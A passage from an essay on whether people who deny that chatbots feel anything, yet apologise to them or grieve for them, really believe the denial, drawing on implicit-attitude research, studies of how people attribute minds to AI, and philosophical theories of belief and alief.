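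The most distinctive prediction is about old conversations. If Maya learned that she would have to explain to a colleague why she had kept an old conversation, she should become more likely to delete it, provided she also had time to think.

### How well implicit measures predict behaviour

If automatic attitudes guide spontaneous acts, scores on indirect measures should predict those acts. Most of the evidence comes from studies that compare scores on the IAT, the timed sorting task, with how people treat members of other groups. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) pooled results from 86 samples and found an average correlation of 0.14 between IAT scores and discrimination. The correlation for questionnaires and other explicit measures was similar, at 0.12.

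A correlation of 0.14 means that IAT scores account for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Suppose a researcher picks two participants at random and predicts that the one with the more biased score will discriminate more. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, she will be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. So even if a similar test predicted behaviour towards chatbots equally well, Maya's score would be almost no help in predicting whether she will apologise.

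The results for different kinds of behaviour fit the MODE model less well. Oswald and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 for what they call microbehaviour, such as facial expressions and posture, and could not rule out that the true figure was zero. For preferences about policies and political candidates, the correlation was 0.13. If automatic attitudes mostly guided acts that people don't control, the correlation should be higher for microbehaviour than for these preferences. The correlation with brain activity was much higher, at 0.42, but it came from only eight samples, and brain activity isn't behaviour towards other people.

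Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, analysed a much larger set of studies, with 36,071 participants. The raw correlation between implicit scores and behaviour was about 0.10. After adjusting for measurement error and for the other kind of measure, they estimated the contribution to predicting behaviour at 0.14 for implicit measures and 0.11 for explicit ones. The two kinds of measure therefore carry somewhat different information, and unreliable tests are not the main reason for the weak correlations. These estimates are tentative, though, because only a fifth of the studies reported how reliable their implicit measure was.

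Kurdi and colleagues also had raters judge how easily people could control each behaviour. Explicit attitudes were almost unrelated to the behaviours that were hardest to control (0.01) and modestly related to the easiest (0.16), as the MODE model predicts. But implicit scores predicted both kinds equally weakly. If the same is true of chatbots, what people say about them should be a poor guide to involuntary reactions such as wincing, but an indirect test might predict those reactions no better than it predicts deliberate acts such as donating.

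Fazio and Olson reply that a controllable act gives people the opportunity to deliberate, but that they also need a motive. Kurdi's team tested controllability and social sensitivity (how much a topic makes people worry about looking prejudiced) but reported their effects separately, whereas the MODE model makes its prediction about people who have both motive and opportunity. In several studies that Fazio and Olson describe, automatic attitudes predicted behaviour among people with little motive to control their prejudice, while highly motivated people showed the reverse pattern. Averaging the two groups could produce a correlation close to zero even though automatic attitudes had influenced everyone. This defence is reasonable, but it means that only a study that measures motive can properly test the model.

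The average also hides large differences between studies. Kurdi and colleagues calculated that correlations in this field should mostly fall between −0.14 and 0.32. Thirteen studies set out to test the link, used the standard IAT with clearly opposite words, measured how people treated one group *relative to* another, and matched the test closely to the behaviour. Their average correlation was 0.37, enough to win the bet about 62% of the time. Six studies that did poorly on these points averaged 0.02. The 0.37 may be too high, since researchers who happen to find a link are more likely to present it as the purpose of their study. It still suggests that a test of whether chatbots seem capable of being hurt would predict apologies better than a test of whether people like chatbots.

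Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), who helped invent the test, defend the small correlations, arguing that statistically small effects can have large consequences for society. Oswald's team replied, in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, that the meta-analyses all show that IAT scores predict discrimination poorly. These positions conflict less than they seem to. A slight tendency to keep talking to a chatbot that seems hurt could be useless for predicting what Maya will do tonight and still make a lot of money for a company with 100 million users.

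### From prediction to cause

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the automatic state causes the act. Replication Index, a blog critical of this research, makes this objection to how Greenwald and colleagues interpret the IAT. For example, someone who talks to a companion app every night may come to associate chatbots with feeling and also get into the habit of apologising to them. Her IAT score would then predict her apologies even though the association didn't cause them.

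A better test is to change people's automatic responses and see whether their behaviour changes too. Patrick Forscher and his colleagues (2019) pooled nearly 500 studies that tried to change scores on implicit measures. The procedures changed scores, often by less than 0.3 standard deviations, but generally had trivial effects on behaviour. The changes in scores also did not account for the changes in behaviour.

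Suppose a procedure reduces people's tendency to associate chatbots with feeling by 0.3 standard deviations, which is a small change. About 38% of those who went through it would still score above the average of those who didn't, compared with 50% if it had no effect. If such scores were only weakly linked to apologies, the procedure would be unlikely to noticeably change how often people apologised.

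These results count against the simplest view, on which an automatic attitude drives behaviour and the IAT measures that attitude. They count less against Gendler, who expects aliefs to change through repeated practice. Most of the procedures took a single session, and fifteen minutes of sorting words is far less practice than months of conversation. The procedures may also have changed how people did the test without changing the underlying state. The editorial *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test* notes that test scores also depend on other abilities, such as overcoming a biased association and working out which answer is correct.

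### Taking a chatbot's advice

There is less evidence about AI, and most of it concerns what people openly say about a machine's mind. Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 Americans about ChatGPT's consciousness and also gave them 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their own answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time, which was no better than people's own first answers. When the advice differed from their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

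People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to take its advice. The correlation was −0.10, and the results were about 50 times as probable if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one. People who rated it as more intelligent did take its advice more often. Among people who attributed almost no capacity for experience to ChatGPT, those who rated its intelligence ten points higher took its advice about three percentage points more often. People who rated its capacity for experience higher took its advice slightly less often, perhaps because people expect an emotional adviser to be less reliable.

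This is roughly what we would expect of people who consult the opinion relevant to the task. But it doesn't show that they deliberated, because someone with a vague impression that ChatGPT is clever would behave the same way. They also did no better after receiving advice than before, and they had little motive to think hard, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious tended to say that they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't follow it more. A researcher who wants to know what guides Maya's behaviour therefore shouldn't rely on asking her.

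One small experiment links people's opinions of a robot to a fairly quick act. Guingrich and Graziano, in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, describe a study by Srinivasan and Takayama in which 48 people watched a film in a room with a robot. It brought them food, offered to clean up and asked for their help. People who saw the robot as acting of its own accord helped it about 50% more quickly. But seeing a robot as acting of its own accord isn't the same as seeing it as able to feel, and helping may itself have changed how people saw the robot, as imagined repairs seem to have done in Tanibe's study.

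### Telling people that an AI can feel

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) changed what people thought about an AI instead of only asking their views. In four experiments with 2,702 Americans, participants read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and summarises information. Some read that Corion was sentient and had felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came through the room. Others read that it was autonomous and had responded to the breeze by deciding to stop doing maths and read about wind. Everyone also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

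In the experiment that varied only sentience, describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its capacity to feel from 6 to 69 out of 100, but raised agreement that considerations of fairness apply to AI by only about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Describing Corion as autonomous also slightly increased moral concern, and it made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that tested autonomy.

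Describing AI as autonomous or sentient did not reliably affect support for banning advanced AI. Autonomy made no difference, while sentience increased support in one experiment, reduced it slightly in the next and had no effect in the largest. A ban on development is also different from legal protection, since someone might want to prevent sentient AI from being built because it could suffer.

The description was about Corion, but the questions about fairness, harm and bans were about AI in general, so the results don't show that people's opinions about whether AI feels have little influence on their moral views. A reader can accept that an invented assistant enjoys breezes while remaining certain that her own chatbot doesn't, which would give her no reason to change her views on AI in general. A fairer test would ask whether Corion's boss should have let it stop work.

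Neither Colombatto's team nor Pauketat's used an indirect measure, so their studies can't show whether an automatic response guided anyone's answers or actions. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that implicit behavioural measures might reveal more nuanced attitudes than their single question about consciousness did.

### A study of both states in the same people

Guingrich and Graziano report that Jaime Banks compared 469 people's explanations of robots' behaviour with their answers when asked whether the agent had a mind, and found no correlation for humanlike AI. A study of which state guides action would add participants' own behaviour to these two measures. It would need each participant's stated opinion, a score on an indirect measure, a spontaneous act and a deliberate one.

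A week before the experiment, participants would write down whether they think a chatbot can be hurt and how sure they are. Many should firmly deny it, as Maya does, but the study should also include people who are unsure and people who think chatbots can be hurt. If everyone held the same opinion, the researcher couldn't tell whether opinions made any difference.

For the indirect measure, participants could take an IAT that compares chatbots with calculators and uses words about being hurt. Taking it on two days would reduce the error in each person's score. *An implicit measure of growth mindset uniquely predicts post-failure learning behavior* is a precedent for using such a test to measure a belief instead of liking, in this case the belief that people can develop their abilities.

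Participants would then work alone with a chatbot that kept making mistakes. It would reply meekly to half the participants and flatly to the rest. Since not everyone will lose their temper, the researcher could have everyone send the chatbot a harsh rating and give them five seconds to add a comment. A kind or apologetic comment would count as the spontaneous act.

The deliberate act would come the next day. Each participant would receive £5 and a copy of any useful notes, so that nobody had a practical reason to keep the conversation. They could keep all the money or spend some of it to save the conversation from deletion. As in the camera experiment, some would have to decide within five seconds and others would have an hour, and half of each group would expect to explain their decision in person. Because everyone would make the same choice, the researcher could see the effects of time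 and motive without comparing different kinds of behaviour, such as a wince and a petition.

The study would need about 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14. It would need about 680 people in each of two groups to show that the correlation was 0.20 in one and 0.05 in the other. The typical study in Kurdi's analysis had 40 participants.

If the MODE model is right, the indirect score should predict who pays to save the conversation, except among people who have an hour to think and must explain their decision. For them, stated opinion should predict payment better. On Risen's account, people can recognise an intuition as mistaken and still act on it, so some firm deniers in that group might say that saving the conversation was pointless and still pay 10p to do it, though few would pay £5.

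The alief account would gain support if firm deniers wrote kinder comments after the meek reply than after the flat one, yet denied that AI is conscious just as firmly afterwards. Gendler could also accept that people with time and motive keep their money, as long as they still feel some reluctance. Her account describes the automatic state and the MODE model describes when people act on it, so the two are compatible.

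An implicit attitude should last longer than one conversation. Someone's score on an implicit-attitude test taken before an experiment should predict how kindly she treats the chatbot in the experiment, and also how kindly she treats a different one a month later. If the score predicted kindness only when the chatbot replied meekly, a response to particular cues would explain her behavior better than a general attitude to chatbots.

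The study could also show that most people's behavior doesn't require any of these explanations. The kind comments might come mainly from participants who thought a chatbot might be hurt, and the indirect score might not help predict kindness beyond their stated opinions. In that case, they would be acting on those opinions. If firm deniers were equally kind after both replies, good manners would be the more likely cause.

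The hardest result to interpret would be a score that predicted nothing while the meek reply still made firm deniers kinder. This wouldn't show that automatic responses have no influence, because a meek reply might affect nearly everyone to a similar degree, leaving few differences between people for a test to predict.

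## Which state is the person's real view

Even if a study showed that Maya follows her guilt when she acts in a hurry and her denial when she thinks something through, a friend could still ask what she *really* thinks. Philosophers have given five main answers. Two more invented users, who deny just as sincerely as Maya that chatbots feel anything, help show how these answers differ.

Lena winces when her chatbot answers an insult mildly, and that is all. She doesn't apologise, and she deletes old conversations without a thought.

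Omar has had the same companion chatbot for six years and can explain why a language model has no feelings. He pays for the account even in months when he doesn't use it, so the company won't shut the chatbot down. He stopped seeing a friend who liked to taunt it. When an update changed its personality, he grieved for weeks, for its sake as well as his own.

### The considered judgement

On Gendler's account, all three users believe that their chatbots feel nothing, because that is what they endorse and reason from. Their aliefs explain why they still respond as if the chatbots feel. Gendler's account would attribute Maya's guilt to an alief because beliefs are supposed to follow the evidence, and her guilt has survived every reason she has for thinking that chatbots aren't conscious.

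Aaron Zimmerman supported the same answer in 2007 by looking at how we criticise people. In his example, as Schwitzgebel reports it, someone absent-mindedly takes the rubbish to where the bin used to be. It would be silly to call this person ignorant or to argue with them about where the bin is. Similarly, giving Maya an article explaining that chatbots have no feelings would be pointless, because she would agree with all of it.

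Albahari also argues that it would be inconsistent to explain the same answers differently in a calm visitor to the Skywalk and a phobic one. Both say the Skywalk is safe, would bet on it and draw the same conclusions from it. The best explanation of what the calm visitor says is that he believes it, so the same explanation should apply to the phobic visitor. Similarly, if Omar and a neighbour who has never used a chatbot give the same reasons for opposing a law to protect AI, Omar presumably believes what the neighbour believes.

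Schwitzgebel objects that Gendler exaggerates the contrast between judgement and habit. When he starts parking in a different place, his feet soon turn the right way as he leaves the office, sometimes immediately. He adds that people cling to political judgements whatever the evidence. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, describes a meat-eater who ignores everything people tell him about cruelty in the meat industry but would change his mind if he visited a slaughterhouse. He also cites an experiment in which basketball experts predicted a result less accurately if they had first analysed their reasons.

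Gendler could reply that she is describing a standard for beliefs, which people often fail to meet. A belief that ignores the evidence falls short of that standard, but the standard doesn't apply to a shudder on a glass floor. This reply works better for Lena's wince than for Omar's grief. If Omar learned that the company had reversed the update, his grief might lift within the hour, before he had exchanged a word with the companion. A feeling that changes with the news looks as responsive to evidence as many opinions are.

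Zimmerman's later work gives a different result for Omar. In *Review of Aaron Z. Zimmerman's Belief*, Langland-Hassan (2021) explains that Zimmerman now identifies beliefs with the information that guides controlled, attentive action. Lena doesn't control her wince, so it still doesn't count against her denial. But Omar has deliberately renewed his subscription for years, which casts doubt on his denial.

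Langland-Hassan objects that pretence can also guide controlled action for years. A murderer may act innocent in everything he does without coming any closer to believing that he is. So Omar's payments and loyalty could, in principle, be part of a long pretence. Mandelbaum (2019), in *Assimilation and control*, argues that the same states cause both automatic and controlled actions. If one state makes Omar both flinch when someone taunts his companion and pay for the companion, it would be strange to call that state a belief only when it makes him pay.

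### The state that shows in action

The philosopher David Hunter thinks that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would achieve one's goals if the belief were true. Omar doesn't want his companion to be harmed, and his payments and loyalty make sense if it can be. On Hunter's account, Omar therefore believes that it feels, although he judges that it doesn't. Hunter calls this an alienated belief and compares it to a smoker's desire for a cigarette that he wishes he didn't want.

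Marley-Payne also wants to connect belief with action, and argues that wordless action can be as intelligent as speech. In one rally against Rafael Nadal, Roger Federer hits three backhands down the same line to keep Nadal on that side, then two hard shots to the other side, and wins the point with a sharply angled return. He has no time to deliberate, but he draws on what he knows about Nadal's speed and adjusts to each shot. Marley-Payne would count any sufficiently sophisticated state that guides action as a belief. This seems to allow the state behind a person's words to count as a belief too.

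The action view doesn't imply that Maya thinks her chatbot can suffer. If it could suffer and she wanted to spare it, she would have reason to apologise, but also to stop giving it tedious work at midnight and to say goodbye before she left. She does neither of the last two. Her conduct as a whole fits her denial, so Hunter and Gendler should agree about what she believes, though for different reasons.

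If Hunter is right, Omar should be able to say, "I believe that my companion has feelings, and that belief is false," but nobody talks that way. Schwitzgebel thinks the sentence sounds wrong because what a person concludes when he considers the question is essential to belief, and the action view leaves it out. Judging a claim false is also one way of *not* treating the world as if the claim were true. Omar's explanations of language models are part of his behaviour, just as his payments are.

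People can, however, describe themselves as an observer would. *The Ethics of Alien Attitudes* distinguishes expressing an opinion from reporting an attitude inferred from one's own behaviour. Omar might look through his bank statements and say, "Apparently I think there's someone in there." This sounds natural, so the awkward sentence doesn't refute Hunter's view. But it doesn't explain why Omar's payments should count for more than his arguments.

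### Neither quite believing nor quite not

Schwitzgebel counts both the denial and the contrary responses toward what the person believes. He treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions to say, do, feel and conclude various things, and a person can have some of them without the others. He compares this with a computer that rarely crashes except after a print job. Its owner can call it stable when his son wants to play games on a plane and unstable when a friend wants to print her dissertation, but neither word is right as a general description.

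The same goes for Omar. We can say he believes chatbots feel nothing if we want to predict which side he will take in a debate, but anyone thinking of joking about deleting his AI companion had better assume he believes it has feelings. A careful description would list what he is disposed to do, without saying simply that he does or doesn't believe chatbots feel.

Schwitzgebel doesn't apply this to every conflict. In a note, he accepts that a man trembling on a high glass floor still believes it will hold him, because the trembling is a narrow and arguably excusable exception. Gendler also denies that her examples are in-between beliefs. Both would therefore agree that Lena fully believes her denial.

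Schwitzgebel considers how many of a person's dispositions conflict with what she says, and especially whether she also draws contrary conclusions. His main example is Juliet, a white professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. But Black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, and she is more surprised when a Black student makes a good point than when other students do. Her bias affects her grading, and she needs more evidence to be convinced that a Black job applicant is intelligent. Maya makes no comparable judgements about her chatbot. She doesn't wonder whether it has had a hard evening, or think that a friend who insults his own chatbot is cruel. She probably comes close to fully believing that it isn't conscious, though Schwitzgebel would not expect a sharp line between believing and not believing.

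A commenter on Schwitzgebel's blog post *two roles for belief attribution* (2017) asked how someone could assert a view so vehemently, and clearly act against it, if there were only "one half-baked state underlying it all". This is possible because an in-between state can consist of strong tendencies that differ between situations. Schwitzgebel describes a woman who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life, rather than half-honest about everything. Similarly, Omar can be completely firm when he argues and still be completely devoted when he pays.

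That answers the commenter's worry but not Albahari's. She wants to know what produces Omar's confident answers, which a list of his dispositions doesn't explain. Schwitzgebel could reply that "belief" was never meant to identify a cause. People who expect it to will find his answer incomplete.

### Two beliefs at once

If either sincere endorsement or a steady pattern of conduct is enough for belief, then Omar believes both that his companion feels nothing and that it feels. Albahari attributes this approach to Brie Gertler and Keith Frankish, among others. Frankish distinguishes "basic belief", which shows in automatic behaviour, from "superbelief", which shows in conscious, controlled thought. On this account, Omar has two states with different roles, which would explain why neither weakens the other.

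Schwitzgebel thinks saying that Omar believes both things is no more helpful than calling the computer both reliable and unreliable. He also asks how two parts of one mind would communicate, and how much they would duplicate. Both parts of Omar's mind would need to know the companion's name, what it is like and which friend taunted it. A representation in some part of the brain is also not automatically a belief, since early stages of vision contain many representations that nobody would call beliefs. A belief has to be connected with much of the rest of what a person thinks, and Schwitzgebel says a case is in between when those connections are only partial.

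An example from Marley-Payne supports the other side. Many people can't say whether any four-letter English word ends in E-N-Y, yet they can easily spell "deny". Ordinary knowledge is therefore often disconnected too, and anyone who requires beliefs to be fully integrated will have to stop counting many uncontroversial cases as beliefs. Omar's knowledge of language models might be disconnected in the same way from whatever guides his care for his companion.

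But once someone points out the word "deny", people immediately put the two pieces of information together. Maya thinks "it feels nothing" while she feels guilty, and the guilt remains. If her guilt came from a second belief, separate storage alone would not explain why both beliefs persist when she has them in mind together. A defender of this view would need to add that conscious thought can't correct the second belief, which makes it seem more like an alief than a belief.

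*Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* considers the more radical possibility that only sensory states are conscious, and that what people call conscious thoughts are mental images, usually of spoken sentences. All belief would then be unconscious, and people would have to work out their own beliefs by interpreting themselves. Maya's "it feels nothing" would be a sentence she hears in her head, and she could be sincere but wrong about what she believes. If this is right, sincerity is much weaker evidence of what someone believes than Gendler needs.

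In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Rowbottom avoids attributing contradictory beliefs to people by proposing that their confidence changes with their circumstances. This may be true of Omar and of the companion user who thinks only at midnight that someone is there, but it isn't true of Maya. Schwitzgebel also asks what a person whose confidence shifts this way believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else.

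### Deciding case by case

Albahari thinks these philosophers are wrong to apply one answer to every conflict. On her *contextual* view, the answer can differ from person to person, depending on the details of the case. She asks how someone with the person's desires would typically act and feel if they believed the opposite of what the person says. If the person does act and feel that way, setting aside their considered statements, they have a second, contradictory belief. If their stated belief is guiding their behaviour and the response only colours it, the response is an alief.

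Albahari bases her account on what belief and alief are for. Belief's function is to represent things accurately and, together with desire, to guide action, while alief's is to save time by preparing the body to react. Most visitors to the Skywalk walk out nervous but grinning, which is not how people behave when they think they might die. They believe it is safe, and an alief makes them hesitate. A phobic visitor who refuses to step onto it, or is terrified until she gets off, behaves just as she would if it were dangerous. Albahari concludes that this visitor believes both that it is safe and that it isn't.

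By this test Lena has an alief, since someone who thought she had just hurt a person would do more than wince. Omar has two beliefs, because his grief, his payments and the lost friendship are what we would expect from a man who thought his companion could suffer.

Maya is harder to classify, because she actually apologizes and isn't just ready to. Albahari discusses a man who flips a light switch although he knows the bulb is broken, and attributes the action to an in-between belief that takes over while his attention lapses. Maya's attention doesn't lapse. But she gives up nothing by apologizing, and she does little else that a person who believed in the chatbot's feelings would do. She may just have an alief that she sees no reason to resist, as Risen's account of acquiescence would suggest.

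Albahari's test depends on knowing what people typically do when they believe that something can suffer, and often they do very little. Many people who think that chickens feel pain eat them anyway. So Maya's failure to say goodbye might show indifference rather than disbelief. A fairer comparison would be with someone who certainly has feelings but whom she hardly knows, such as a telephone helpline worker. She would not hang up on him mid-sentence, or ring him at midnight to have a list alphabetised. This comparison supports Albahari's verdict on Maya. It won't always give a clear result, though, because some people's behaviour will match the belief only about halfway.

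### Is the disagreement only about a word?

The table shows what each view implies about the three users.

| View | Lena, who only winces | Maya | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered judgement (Gendler) | Believes it feels nothing | Believes it feels nothing | Believes it feels nothing |
| Action (Hunter) | Believes it feels nothing | Believes it feels nothing, going by her conduct as a whole | Believes it feels |
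| In-between (Schwitzgebel) | Believes it feels nothing | Close to believing it feels nothing | In between |
| Two beliefs (Gertler) | Perhaps both | Perhaps both | Both |
| Case by case (Albahari) | Believes it feels nothing, with an alief | Probably the same as Lena | Both |

I put "perhaps" for Lena because Albahari reads Gertler as finding a second belief even in the hesitant visitor to the Skywalk, though Marley-Payne reads Gertler as recognising only the belief that shows in action. Everyone else agrees about Lena, and there is little serious disagreement about Maya. The views differ most over Omar.

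Much of that disagreement is verbal. Gendler, Hunter and Schwitzgebel could agree on everything Omar would say, feel and do in any situation, and still disagree about what to call it. Schwitzgebel admits that his dispute with Gendler is partly about terminology, but he thinks the term is worth arguing over. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* defends a demanding notion of belief on the grounds that it expresses our values better and encourages people to examine themselves. If believing in equality required only the right judgement, Juliet could be satisfied with her judgement and not examine how she feels and acts.

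The choice of word also affects what people count. In an opinion survey, Omar would be counted among those who don't believe that AI can feel. A company would be badly misled if it used that count to estimate how many customers would protest if it shut down their AI companions.

Other parts of the disagreement are about how minds work. Thompson points out that explaining such cases means questioning the person's rationality, questioning the unity of her mind, or recognising more kinds of mental state. Gertler and Frankish give up some of the mind's unity, while Gendler adds a kind of state. Evidence could count for or against either approach. The test, as with implicit attitudes, is whether the state leads to inferences. If Omar read that his companion's software keeps running between messages, he might infer that it gets lonely and start writing more often.

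Jenson (2015) argues, more drastically, that belief is a strong candidate for elimination. If several independent ways of measuring something give wildly different results, he says, that is a reason to think it doesn't exist. He thinks psychologists have found such differences between what people report and what their behaviour indicates. This seems too pessimistic about ordinary cases. What Maya says about when the shop shuts agrees with when she hurries there, and thousands of her other beliefs are like this. Omar's case gives us a reason to stop looking for a single belief about his companion, but not to stop talking about beliefs in general.

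### The same conflict in reverse

Peters calls it in-between belief when a user sincerely says that chatbots are conscious but her timed associations suggest otherwise. If Schwitzgebel's account is right, the term should also apply to a user who denies that chatbots are conscious but whose associations suggest that they are, because in-between belief depends only on how well a person's dispositions fit what she says.

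Peters's example is weak by Schwitzgebel's standard, though. Schwitzgebel doesn't treat a biased test score as enough to call someone racist, and his example of in-between belief is Juliet, whose contrary responses occur in much of her life. A user whose only contrary response is a quick pairing of "chatbot" with "insentient" is more like Lena than Omar. She may fully believe that chatbots are conscious and make the pairing only because she has spent forty years around machines that weren't.

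A better counterpart to Omar would be a woman who sincerely says that her chatbot suffers, yet insults it for fun, never feels bad about this and deletes it to free up space on her phone. Omar's case would still be better evidence of a divided mind. The woman may fully believe that the chatbot suffers and be callous, as plenty of people are about suffering they believe in. Schwitzgebel makes a similar allowance for a skater who knows that the ice is thin but doesn't warn anyone, because he would enjoy seeing them fall in. Indifference can't explain why Omar grieves for something that he says has no feelings, although something else might, such as a long pretence.

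The two also differ in what they risk. If her chatbot can suffer, she harms it by not acting on what she says, while Omar loses money and a friend by not acting on what he says. These differences affect how we should judge the two people, but not whether each person's states are consistent.

### Beliefs, values and responsibility

When Maya's friend asks for her real view, he could be asking what she believes, what she cares about, or what he can fairly hold her to. These questions can have different answers.

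If Maya would gladly take a pill that stopped her from ever feeling guilty towards a chatbot, her guilt is a nuisance to her, like a craving to someone who has given up smoking. But she might refuse the pill because she doesn't want to become someone who can be nasty to a meek voice and feel nothing. Her guilt would then express something she values, even though she still thought the chatbot had no feelings. Omar would almost certainly refuse the pill. That shows how much he values his companion, but he could value it this much whatever he believed about its feelings.

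Responsibility is separate from belief and value, because people can be responsible for things they neither believe in nor value. Daryl Cameron, Keith Payne and Joshua Knobe (2010), in *Do Theories of Implicit Race Bias Change Moral Judgments?*, tested how people judge someone who discriminates because of an implicit bias. They described the bias to some participants as unconscious and to others as automatic, meaning hard to control. Participants held the person less responsible when the bias was described as unconscious than when it was described as automatic or than when they had read no theory of implicit bias.

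So a psychologist's choice of description can change how much blame people assign. "Implicit attitude" suggests something hidden to many readers, which would tend to excuse a person, but Maya and Omar both know how they respond. If people judged them as they judged the biased person, calling their responses automatic would excuse them less than calling them unconscious. The comparison is limited because discrimination harms someone and guilt towards a chatbot usually doesn't. Omar's partner might still object to how much of their money he spends on the companion, and saying that he doesn't believe it has feelings would be no defence.

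Schwitzgebel, following Robert Brandom and others, points out that sincerely avowing something commits a person to some effort to live accordingly. For Juliet this is clearly good, and it is one reason he doesn't want to treat her correct judgement as enough. Zimmerman advises people who reject racism to believe that they have no racist beliefs, partly because thinking otherwise would distress them. Langland-Hassan replies that someone who is horrified to find such beliefs in herself may try harder to get rid of them. It is less obvious that Maya should try to get rid of her guilt. If the same reaction makes her apologise to colleagues, training herself out of it could do more harm than a few unnecessary apologies to a chatbot.

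We also have a reason to distrust anyone's feeling about which state is the real Maya. In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they consider morally good, so observers with different moral values disagreed about the same person's true self. In one study, participants read about a man whose beliefs about homosexuality conflicted with his feelings. Their own values affected which side they saw as his true self, regardless of which was the belief and which was the feeling.

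If people judge Maya in the same way, someone who thinks we should be kind to chatbots will say that her guilt shows what she really thinks, and that her denial is just something she has learned to say. Someone who finds such kindness foolish will say that the denial is her real view and the guilt is a glitch. Both will think they have noticed something about Maya, but they may only be relying on their own opinion of chatbots. Maya could make the same mistake about herself. She will probably identify with her denial if she is proud of being hard-headed, or with her guilt if she is proud of being kind.

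Newman and his colleagues asked about the true self, not belief, so their results don't show that philosophers' theories of belief rest on the same bias. But phrases such as "deep down" and "what she really thinks" make it easy to confuse the two. To test whether people do this, a researcher could describe Omar to participants who approve of his devotion and to others who find it ridiculous, then ask both groups what he believes.

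Narrower questions are safer in Maya's case. If her friend wants to know whether she thinks the chatbot feels anything, he should take her word for it, because nearly everything else she does agrees with it. Her guilt is better evidence of how she thinks people should treat anyone who responds meekly to an insult. The friend could not rely on Omar's words or grief in this way, and would have to say which part of Omar's life he was asking about.
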